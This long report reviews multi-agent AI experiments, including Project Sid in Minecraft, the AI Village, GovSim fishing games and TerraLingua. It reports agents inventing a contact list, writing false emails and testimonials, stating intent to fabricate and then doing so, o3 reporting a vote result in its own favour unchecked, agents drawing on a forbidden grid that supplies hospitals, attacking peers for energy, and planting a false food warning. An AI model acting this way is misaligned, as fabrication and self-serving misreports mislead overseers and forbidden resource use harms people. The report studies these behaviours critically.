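Altera had introduced the project in September 2024 with a video that made bolder claims. According to Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*, Altera said in the video that agents had formed a merchant hub, and that the most active trader was a priest who bribed townsfolk to convert. CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* adds that the agents used gems as currency in a market economy, and that a farmer called Olivia gave up her personal ambitions for the village. It also describes two worlds, under leaders modelled on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, where agents amended a shared constitution in Google Docs.

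The paper reports none of these episodes and contains no data on trade, currency or bribes. They may well have happened in some run. The paper's example priest starts with 16 diamonds, which he could have used as bribes, and Altera's *What is Project Sid?* lists trade among the activities the company had measured. But without the prompts or any counts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the priest came up with bribery himself or how often it worked. This is a pity, because a priest who buys converts and a farmer torn between her own plans and feeding her neighbours would be more relevant to strategy than most of what the paper reports.

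The video also claimed that the agents had collected 32 per cent of all Minecraft items, five times more than anyone had reported for an individual agent. This figure appears to refer to the 320-item total. If so, it compares the combined total of 49 agents with that of one, and CryptoSlate was wrong to suggest that it might demonstrate the advantages of collaboration.

Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* repeats the stories of the gem currency and the crooked priests. A passage from MIT Technology Review, reproduced in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, describes agents that developed specialist roles after "just a nudge" in their prompts and "with no further inputs from their human creators". This description is roughly accurate for the village experiment but not for the priests or the influencers, whose opinions and missions came from the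 researchers. Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* does mention that the testers got some agents to spread the religion.

Yang's favourite story is more convincing. In one of Altera's daily runs, some agents couldn't find certain villagers and reported them to the mayor as lost. The mayor decided to organise a search party and told his son, who had recently converted to Pastafarianism. The son merged the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches as a beacon. Yang calls this "completely emergent", but adds that the prompts had told the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to run the town. The agents themselves came up with the plan that combined these two missions. However, this is only one episode, and Yang says the simulation turns out quite differently each time.

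### After Project Sid

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits. Their agents had no vision and poor spatial reasoning, so they were bad at building things together. They also lacked robust drives such as survival or curiosity. Because language models learn from human writing, the agents can't show how democracy or money would arise among beings that had never heard of either.

Altera's own post reports that agents collected items fastest when they pursued their own goals and talked little, but then they failed at tasks that required collaboration. In a hierarchy where a queen delegated to managers and managers to workers, one agent's failure to communicate could derail the whole group. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reports that groups got stuck in loops of polite agreement until Altera added mechanisms to break them.

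Members of the public who played with the agents found them too independent. Yang told BBC Science Focus that the agents would announce that they wanted to do their own thing and run away, and that people didn't want a product like that. By August 2025, when Prosus (2025) announced that it had led a $33 million funding round for the company, Altera had become Fundamental Research Labs. Its new products were office tools. *Fundamental Research Labs Secures $33M Series A for Developing AI Agents* (Velazquez, 2025) lists an Excel agent called Shortcut and a general assistant called Fairies.

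A much more capable group of agents has since played Minecraft, although it was a team and not a society. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes four agents with a shared goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The researchers assigned no roles. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, one agent proposed a division of labour in chat within about ten minutes. One agent ended up handling food and beds, another diamonds, another iron and tools, and the last the portal they needed. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that they warned each other of threats and recovered items from dead teammates. They killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes, with 605 deaths.

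Unlike the roles in Altera's villages, these roles served a goal that the team verifiably reached. But a single run doesn't show that the team succeeded because it divided the work. Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier run in which a lone Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon in under four hours, on a harder setting and with one death. That agent had 37 ready-made tools, whereas the Gemini team wrote its own programs, so the times aren't comparable.

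## Coordination toward real goals in the AI Village

The dragon hunt in Minecraft did not show whether four agents did better together than one would have alone. The same question applies to the AI Village, where agents raise money, look for venues and recruit volunteers in the real world. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, has run the Village every weekday since April 2025. Because the agents usually share a goal, the Village mainly tests whether they can split up work, pass on accurate information and catch each other's mistakes.

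### One computer each and a shared chat

Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a place in a shared group chat. In principle it can do anything a person can do at a computer. Staff announce each goal in the chat and then mostly leave the agents alone. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, they send perhaps one to four more messages a week to steer the work.

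An agent keeps its memory file when the goal changes, but it still forgets things. Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. If an agent realises it has forgotten something, it can ask a search tool, and another model answers from the chat transcript. A teammate may also remind it, or it may find the information in its project files on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

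Between April and December 2025, 19 models in the AI Village worked on 16 goals, with a new goal every one to four weeks. Tekofsky says these goals lasted 20 to 80 hours, although AI Digest's timeline also lists several one-week goals of 15 hours. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and ended the year with 11 running four hours a day. By the time Kozobarich described it in 2026, it had 27 agents running eight hours a day.

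With so many agents, staff now usually split the chat into two rooms, #best and #rest. The most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind goes into #best, along with the best open-source model. The others go into #rest, so that they can't distract the strongest agents. In June 2026, #best contained Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Staff asked #best to organise an event and gave #rest the looser goal "Surprise each other!". Staff have also opened the Village's transcripts to researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing them.

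### Money, guests and volunteers

Three of the 2025 goals produced results that are easy to count, and staff set two of them again in 2026. The hours are how long the Village ran on each goal.

| Goal | Hours | Result | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity (April–May 2025) | 66 | $1,984 | Viewers advised in the chat and were the main donors |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people (May–June 2025) | 48 | 23 guests | Viewers and staff solved several problems, and a volunteer hosted |
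| Run an experiment on people (September 2025) | 36 | 39 of 126 responses | Staff stepped in so that agents didn't mislead participants |
| Raise money for charity again (2026) | Similar to 2025 | $510 | No people in the chat |
| Organise an event (June 2026) | 36 | 15 guests | An experienced organiser for a week, and $1,000 |

Fundraising totals are a poor measure of the agents' ability. The 2026 agents were much more capable than those of 2025 but raised about a quarter as much. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to a smaller and less excited audience, since most of the money in 2025 had come from people following the agents' progress. The novelty had also worn off.

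The newer agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for agents. Even with a smaller audience, a fundraiser should look for people with money, and none of the agents managed to redirect the campaign towards them.

For the 2025 event, GPT-4.1 wrote an interactive story called *Resonance* and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides. OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue. Over 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sent seven between them. Sonnet began negotiating with one venue, then learned that it cost $7,500. Although o3 had invented a budget, the agents had no money.

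AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how people kept the event on course. A viewer offered to phone a library on the agents' behalf, and then pointed out that they could book it online. By day 20 staff had told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. Someone else noticed that the sign-up form didn't work. Staff supplied a livestreamer, and Larissa Schiavo, who had answered Sonnet's appeal on Twitter, read out the slides. (Viewers also wasted the agents' time, for example by asking for emails about budgies.)

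Staff closed the chat to the public in the summer of 2025. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which compares long, open-ended tests of agents, lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only". That description is roughly right for many later goals but not for the first fundraiser or the first event.

For the 2026 event, staff hired Schiavo and told her she could push back on the agents' proposals. The agents had a venue and a sign-up page on the first day. In 2025 this had taken weeks, but this time Schiavo offered them a choice of two venues and had money to pay for one. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came.

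AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) describes the week in detail. Claude Fable 5 joined partway through, tested the materials by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found several faults that the agents then fixed. Just before the event, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 because of a US export control directive, and the remaining agents shared out the outstanding jobs. They still duplicated work several times that day. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both produced the same one-page guide for the helpers.

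Timing was a bigger problem. When Schiavo gave Opus 4.8 its cue to welcome the guests, the model was updating its memory file and took 69 seconds to respond. Kimi K2.6 missed a later cue for the same reason. Such delays do no harm when agents exchange documents over several days, but they can ruin a live performance in which each speaker waits for the previous one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The warning should be taken seriously because an earlier AI-written summary on the timeline reports no response from the more than 50 charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that the agents emailed, while Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two replies from one of them.

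In the experiment, the agents wanted to find out how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They recruited fewer than a third of the 126 participants they needed, and the design had no control condition, a group that doesn't get the treatment and serves as a comparison. According to the timeline, the agents had also never implemented the conditions they planned to test. Several agents had worked on the study for two weeks, but they discovered this only after collecting the responses. Because of these flaws in the design, even a full sample couldn't have answered their question.

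### The 93-person contact list

The most damaging known failure of coordination came during the 2025 event. Once the agents had settled on a park, they needed guests. o3 claimed to have a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

There was now a file with the right name but no contents. It looked like a lost list, so all four agents tried to recover it. Several people told them in the chat that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Opus 4 then tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet did something similar and added three venues. o3 eventually added some local media outlets.

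The agents gave up the search after four days. At two hours a day, it took at least eight hours of each agent's time, about a sixth of the 48 hours the Village spent on the event.

Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with what others claim. AI Digest adds that the other agents often believed o3's inventions and recorded them in their memories as facts. An agent that reads such a note in its next session can't easily tell that the only source was a teammate's guess. The empty file probably added to the problem because it looked like independent evidence.

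A group should be good at catching this kind of mistake if its members check claims independently. Suppose each of the other three agents had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly accepting o3's claim. All three would have accepted it less than 3 per cent of the time if they had checked it independently (0.3³ = 0.027), but 30 per cent of the time if two of them had copied the third. These agents came from three different companies, so running different models evidently doesn't guarantee independent checking.

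True information didn't always spread so easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro made some fairly good art for the story and emailed one image to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest was still trying to work out why some information entered the group's shared memory and some didn't. The agents may have ignored the image because the slides already had pictures, although bad ones, whereas every agent could see a use for a list of guests.

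During the same goal, o3 also held on to its role as leader. Viewers urged the agents to hold an election. Sonnet voted for o3 to stay on and Opus 4 voted against, while Gemini missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay by default. When the agents put the question to a public vote, o3 reported a result in its favour without checking the votes. Sonnet checked them and found that 9 out of 13 were against o3, which then stepped down.

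This was a rare conflict of interests within a shared goal, and this time the group did correct a false claim. The difference may be that Sonnet could check a vote count, whereas searching a computer could not have proved as quickly that a mailing list didn't exist anywhere. Nobody knows whether o3 had a lasting desire to lead or just tended to volunteer and then fill gaps with convenient guesses.

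### One agent against the whole Village

Tekofsky's 2025 review reports in its limitations section that AI Digest ran a few trials in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals. The lone agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village.

Taken at face value, this means that the agents gained nothing overall from working together. If n agents achieve Vₙ together and one achieves V₁ alone, the gain from adding agents is Vₙ/V₁. The trials suggest a ratio near 1. With 11 agents, each would then contribute on average a mere 9 per cent of what one agent achieves alone, at about eleven times the cost if all of them use similar amounts of computing. (Binksmith put the Village's running costs in June 2026 at around $10,000 a month.)

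Even agents that never communicate should often beat a single agent, because a group gets more attempts. If each agent has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one of four independent agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴, or about 76 per cent. Agents that communicate should do better than that to justify the effort. If the Village only matches one agent on tasks like this, its members must be interfering with each other's work.

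The contact list shows how that can happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did similar damage when its complaints about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. Tekofsky suggests that the best agents may be more capable alone, because weaker agents in the Village sometimes derail them. Splitting the agents into #best and #rest might reduce this problem, but AI Digest hasn't published a comparison of results with and without the split.

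Other groups of agents have also accomplished less than their size would suggest. *Open-World Evaluations* describes a week-long project at the software company Cursor where a swarm of agents wrote the engine that displays pages in a web browser. When the swarm had no hierarchy, only two or three of its agents did effective work, and it had to be reorganised.

The Village's trials are nevertheless weak evidence. Tekofsky doesn't report how many there were, which models and goals they involved, or how anyone judged effectiveness. "Similarly effective" could mean that two groups of people would have found the results equally impressive, or that two totals were close. If there were only a handful of trials, even a large benefit from teamwork could go unnoticed.

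How much a team appears to gain over a lone agent also depends on which agent worked alone. If a team has one strong agent that would score 10 on its own and three weak ones that would each score 4, a team score of 10 only matches the strongest member but is almost double the average member's score of 5.5. A lone Claude Opus 4.5 would be much harder to beat than a lone o3.

For some goals, a group can do little better than a single agent. An event needs one venue, one date and one sign-up form, so ten more agents can't organize it ten times as fast. Fundraising depends on how many people are watching, whoever runs the campaign. A group is more likely to do better when the work splits into many separate pieces. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* reports that in early 2026 the agents expanded a log of the Village's history from 276 to 487 events in a coordinated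 sprint. One agent could have done this, but probably not as quickly.

Some evidence suggests that talking to each other helps agents. In a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents told each other which games they were beating, and those that then chose the same games scored higher than they would have playing alone.

A fair test would need three arms with the same models, starting memories and total number of actions. A single agent would take all the actions in the first arm. Several agents would divide them in the other two, with no contact in the second and with the chat in the third. Comparing the first two arms would show the value of separate attempts, and comparing the last two would show whether communication helps or hurts. Each arm would need many runs, since one invented contact list can waste a sixth of a group's time. Ideally the goals would not depend on a public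 audience, because, as Tekofsky notes, the first fundraiser run by AI agents can happen only once.

### False claims with and without stated intent

Few of the false statements agents made in the Village showed any sign of intent to deceive. Over two weeks in late 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting a benefits screening tool and a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

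Some claims became more exaggerated as agents passed them on. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, turned down the screening tool in separate replies to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the others that Heifer had "validated" it and that this was "social proof". Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection, and its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's version. But over dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 came to claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

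The agents spread a false claim that began with Sonnet's misreading, but they also made up many others on their own. When the same agents promoted the puzzle game, they had no such claim to copy, and most of them still began inventing things after about 5 to 10 emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all of them truthful.

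o3 had a different habit. When it couldn't find some piece of information, it filled the gap with plausible placeholder data, and later forgot that the data was fake. In one test, staff gave agents fresh memories and asked them to make a personal website, and o3 invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it.

In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that nobody had yet caught a Village agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then lying. AI Digest then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so. These agents gave fake web addresses, for instance, or reported actions they had never taken.

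That is about one summary in 1,700. That figure isn't the rate at which the agents lie, since many summaries must concern routine steps where a lie would serve no purpose. The review could also find only intentions that the agents had put into words, and the summaries it covered can leave some of those out. The emails contained far more than 64 false claims, and Tekofsky found no stated intent behind them.

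Like the false food warning in TerraLingua, the 64 cases connect a plan to an action, but AI Digest doesn't report what the agents gained from their fabrications. They don't seem to have gained much from the emails, since the only NGO known to have replied about the screening tool had already said no.

### What newer models stopped doing

Tekofsky's best evidence of progress comes from comparing models made by the same company. o3 regularly abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets and believed it had a phone and a budget, whereas GPT-5.2 had done neither by the end of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced it was trapped, when it was actually misclicking, and published a plea for help, but Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Early agents sometimes planned to attend their own events in person, while later ones more often assumed they were being tested.

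GPT-5.2 had much less time to make mistakes than o3, though. o3 had spent months in the Village, while GPT-5.2 arrived after GPT-5.1, which only joined in November. Staff also kept improving the scaffold. It now tells Gemini agents to look up a button's position before clicking it, which may prevent some of the misclicks that led to Gemini 2.5 Pro's despairing messages.

Newer agents also got more done. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 8, and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum to Sonnet's 8. Making exhibits faster didn't help the museum, though, because the group couldn't publish most of them. AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025* reports that the agents made over 52 exhibits but struggled so much with permissions that only 6 were visible on the museum's public page.

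Fabrication had not disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had joined the Village only that autumn, both wrote false emails about the screening tool. In 2026, GPT-5.4 did not get stuck in loops as GPT-4.1 had, but it did a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history to check what was going on.

Gemini 3.1 Pro formed a new false belief during the 2026 fundraiser. It noticed that agents on some discussion threads were only talking to themselves, and sensibly made a note to avoid those threads. When it later condensed its memory file, it changed the note into a warning that reading the threads would cause "context collapse within the simulation".

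## Acquiring and sharing scarce resources

The AI Village's agents lost nothing when a fundraiser failed or a museum stayed mostly hidden. In several other worlds, agents can run out of fish, battery power or food, so they have to decide how much to take for themselves and how much to leave for others.

In economics, the commons problem is a social dilemma in which a shared resource runs out if everyone takes too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a simulation, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), for language-model agents.

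### A month at the lake

In GovSim's fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A run lasts up to 12 months, and each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The agents see what everyone caught and discuss it.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

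With a stock of h tons, the largest sustainable catch is h/2, the largest x for which 2(h − x) ≥ h. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. To refill the lake by the following month, the group must leave 50 tons, so it can catch only 30, or 6 tons each instead of 10. Over the two months, the greedy agent gains 6 tons and each of the others loses 4. An agent therefore gains by overfishing as long as the others help to restore the stock, although the group as a whole is 10 tons worse off.

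If all five agents overfish, catching 12 tons each a month, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 80 to 40, and they empty the lake in the third month. Each ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 for a year of catching 10 tons a month.

The agents have few ways to stop one that overfishes. They can't fine or expel it. They can argue with it or catch more fish themselves, but catching more brings the collapse closer.

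### Survival rates in 2024

Piatti and colleagues also presented the same arithmetic as a shared pasture and as a river that factories pollute. They tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. Each run used five instances of one model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirms, so these were single-model populations. The main results for 13 of the models were:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Mean months survived | Mean harvest per agent (maximum 120) |
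|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

A harvest of 20 per agent is one fifth of a full lake, so most of the eight weakest models used up nearly everything in the first month.

These rates describe models that are long outdated, but the explanation is still useful. The researchers gave each model small test problems outside the game. When asked to choose a harvest on their own, models picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer in the game (R² = 0.92), although a stronger model may be better at both.

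The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit. Average survival rose by four months. Many of these agents had apparently overfished because they hadn't worked out the limit, not because they were greedy. But the sentence also raised the moral question "What if everybody did that?", which Piatti and colleagues call universalization. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this idea from the effect of being told the limit.

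Conversation also helped, as the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more without the monthly discussion. This measure is lenient, since an agent counts as overusing only if it alone takes more than the sustainable catch for the whole group. The 20-ton catch in the example above wouldn't count. The agents also did little policing, and only about 1 per cent of their remarks excused or punished anyone's behaviour.

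In a test of this peaceful arrangement, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle in before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the average harvest almost halved. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. The published averages cover the whole group, so they don't show whether the newcomer profited from its greed.

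### Newer models at the lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun with recent models, though its game is harsher. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and it is permanently eliminated if they don't cover the shortfall.

In the abundant setting, the lake can supply 50 units a round, and the five agents need 35. In the "fatal" setting, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28, exactly enough for four agents. The table covers runs in which the agents could talk but not make laws, with five runs per model and setting.

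| Model | Abundant: runs lasting 12 rounds | Abundant: mean survivors | Fatal: runs lasting 12 rounds | Fatal: mean survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 3.0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 4.0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 5.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 4.6 | 80% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 3.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 0% | 0 |
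| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.6 | 60% | 0.6 |

Most of these models can sustain a rich lake. The exception is Haiku 4.5, whose agents overfished in every round and whose runs ended after 2.6 rounds on average.

Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way. Its agents never overfished and the lake always lasted, but on average more than three of the five starved, even though the lake could have fed them all. GPT-5.4 Mini's figures imply that every agent caught exactly 7 units in every round, which was ideal while the lake stayed the same size. Once the lake shrank to the fatal level, all of this model's runs ended after seven rounds.

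In other runs, Rehm let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the abundant setting, the share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though this result is only suggestive (p = 0.035 before correction for multiple tests and 0.211 after). Haiku 4.5 went from 0 to 80 per cent, while Mistral Small 4 got worse. In the fatal setting, laws helped in only one run out of 40.

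In the fatal setting, four of the five agents can live off the lake if one leaves early enough. Agents in this setting did propose exile, but 91 of the 118 bills that named members to exile would have removed at least two at once, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents facing removal voted yes 6 per cent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes only 18 per cent of the time.

The form of the bill also affected how agents voted. In a controlled test with one law, voters approved the immediate removal of a named agent 8 per cent of the time. When the removal would happen later and the ballot didn't name the victim, they approved it 55 per cent of the time, and most of them mentioned the removal in their explanations.

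It is hard to judge from this how well the agents pursued their interests, because those interests were easy to change. Under fatal scarcity, agents given a sentence about duty to the community accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for agents given a sentence about self-interest.

Starting the community with 100 units in a shared treasury raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and ten of these runs ended with all five agents alive. When agents instead reasoned at length before making proposals and voting, the share was also 27.5 per cent, but every group that avoided starvation had removed members.

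### Sharing, stealing and attacking

Other simulations give agents that are short of resources more direct options. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) put four agents running on the same model into a world where each used one unit of power per turn and had to last 13 turns. In the scarcest setting, all four could survive if each drew 2.5 units from a shared battery. They could also give power to each other, or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that, according to their prompt, supplied hospitals and homes.

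Across 11 models, agents gave each other almost nothing. Those that behaved ethically survived only half the time, although all of them could have survived by cooperating. The rules may have discouraged gifts, since the giver and receiver first had to meet at a particular table. Even so, agents that showed restraint towards humans did little to help each other.

Nearly half of the models used the forbidden grid more when power was scarce. In some runs, agents used it up to 36 times, even when they started with enough power to survive. Using it 36 times yields 360 units, but four agents need only 52 in total for the whole run, so survival can't explain this much use.

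Mohammadi and Yavari told agents about simulated feelings of guilt and satisfaction, which reduced forbidden use by up to 54 per cent. They also report that cooperation rose by more than 1,000 per cent, though from a level near zero.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests agents in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. In the most extreme test, two agents stood side by side with 20 energy each and no food. Standing still used 1 energy per step and moving used 2. An agent could share its energy or attack the other and take its energy. The prompt did not give survival as a goal, and in half of the tests it presented the world as a game.

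| Model | Attacked: default prompt | Attacked: "game" prompt | Shared: default prompt | Shared: "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
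| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per cell. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and its true rate could be anywhere from 36 to almost 100 per cent. Only GPT-4o attacked more than 80 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 never attacked, although the paper's abstract reports rates above 80 per cent for "the strongest models".

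An attack could double an agent's remaining energy, so it made some sense as a way to stay alive longer. But one agent first sent its victim a warning that a competent opponent would have used: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

Where food was available, GPT-4o agents in a population of up to 60 shared often and attacked only occasionally, so the two-agent test doesn't show a fixed tendency to violence. Single agents collected two to three times as much energy when the software described their surroundings with a list of coordinates instead of a text map. Najarro and colleagues want results to survive incidental changes like this one. By that standard, a low foraging score is weak evidence of a model's ability or inability to plan.

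### Energy and death in TerraLingua

TerraLingua combines scarcity with reproduction and a written record. Its 20 founders start with 50 energy each on a 50-by-50 grid. They lose 1 energy per step and gain energy by walking onto food. An agent that never eats dies after 50 steps, and even a well-fed one dies after 100.

An agent can spend energy to create a child, which receives some of the parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its personality. It can also give energy to a neighbour or take energy from one without permission. Each agent gets one action per step, so it can't walk towards food while stealing or writing.

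At least one theft had consequences. An agent called being11 took 5 energy from being14, which took energy back "in self-defense" and warned that it would keep defending itself. Being11 soon moved north to avoid further conflict. A test of strategy needs to elicit this kind of adaptation, although here it lasted only a few steps.

The agents' notes and other texts are called artifacts. An artifact's creator decides how long it will last, possibly forever. Other agents can carry it, edit it or destroy it, but they can read it only if they hold it or stand on its square.

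In the core setting, food is scarce and clustered, artifacts require no energy, and agents see only the current step and their own short private note. Agents are prompted to choose their own goals, with exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing or fighting as suggestions. The other conditions change parts of this setup.

| Condition | Change from the core setting | Mean population lifetime (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
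|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Long memory | Agents see the previous 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only the rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | The prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Inert | Agents can write artifacts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread food, and 20 previous steps | 419 | 3.70 |
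| Artifact cost | Each artifact costs 10 energy | Graph only | Graph only |
| No personality | Agents have no personality traits | Graph only | Graph only |

The paper's main text plots the means for the last two conditions without giving their values, but it describes populations with costly artifacts as dying out quickly.

*TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates when survival pressure, limited memory, moderate motivation and readable artifacts are in balance. The core setting did combine fairly long survival with steady writing, but according to the table, the populations that lasted longest were those whose agents couldn't read each other's artifacts.

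The researchers attribute this to a lower cognitive load. Readable notes may also have drawn agents into meetings and projects that didn't feed them. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The guides and food maps may have helped individual agents that read them, but there is no sign that they helped populations last.

Population lifetime is also a strange measure of success, since even a well-fed population dies out if its members have too few children. The creative populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than a founder can live. Writing ten artifacts takes only ten turns, so the writing alone can't explain the collapse. More likely, the populations died out because the agents neglected food and almost never reproduced, though nobody had asked them to keep the population going.

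### How far the TerraLingua results go

Each average comes from five runs. A standard rank test comparing two sets of five runs finds a significant difference only if at most two of the 25 possible pairings go against the trend. The paper shows the spread of its results but doesn't report such a test for lifetimes.

The researchers also stopped every run at 3,000 steps, so an average can hide very different outcomes. For example, the core setting's average of 1,671 steps could come from two runs that reached the limit and three that died out around step 785. In that case, most populations would have lasted less than half as long as the average.

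The abundance condition is even harder to interpret. The paper argues that plentiful food led agents to defend territory instead of cooperating, but these agents also saw more previous steps than those in the core setting. The long-memory condition is a better comparison because its agents saw the same 20 previous steps. Lifetimes were still shorter in the abundance condition, at 419 steps compared with 755, but its food was also spread evenly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of food.

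All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The results for long memory may therefore reflect how this one model handles longer prompts, and a stronger model might make better use of the same history.

A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled behaviour in the logs, such as altruism and aggression, then checked its labels in a second pass. The researchers also compared its analyses with human assessments. Even so, the number of labels can differ from the number of actions. In the creative condition, the average agent made 9.62 artifacts but received only 4.22 labels for artifact creation.

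The paper also reports aggression inconsistently. It gives the inert condition the highest rate, at 0.12 labels per agent, but then describes abundance, at 0.093, as more aggressive than the other conditions. (Abundance does rank highest among groups.) A simpler check would be to add up the energy that agents took and gave, which the software has to track anyway.

### The false food warning

Agents in TerraLingua mostly cooperated, and the labels rarely recorded deception. The clearest case of deception is the false warning about food in the south, although only the logged reasoning shows that it was deliberate. An agent that had misread its map might have written the same note in good faith.

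The set-up may have encouraged the lie. Each agent has an honesty score, with the low end of the scale meaning "calculating, status-seeking". The paper's account of the episode doesn't include this agent's score. If it was low, the lie came partly from the set-up, although the agent still had to work out that a note about food could keep rivals away.

Writing the false artifact used up a turn but nothing else. Nearby agents could see its name, FoodWarning1, but only those that stepped onto its square or picked it up could read where food was supposedly scarce. The paper doesn't report how many did, or whether the agent that wrote the warning ate any better afterwards.

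### Did anyone stay ahead?

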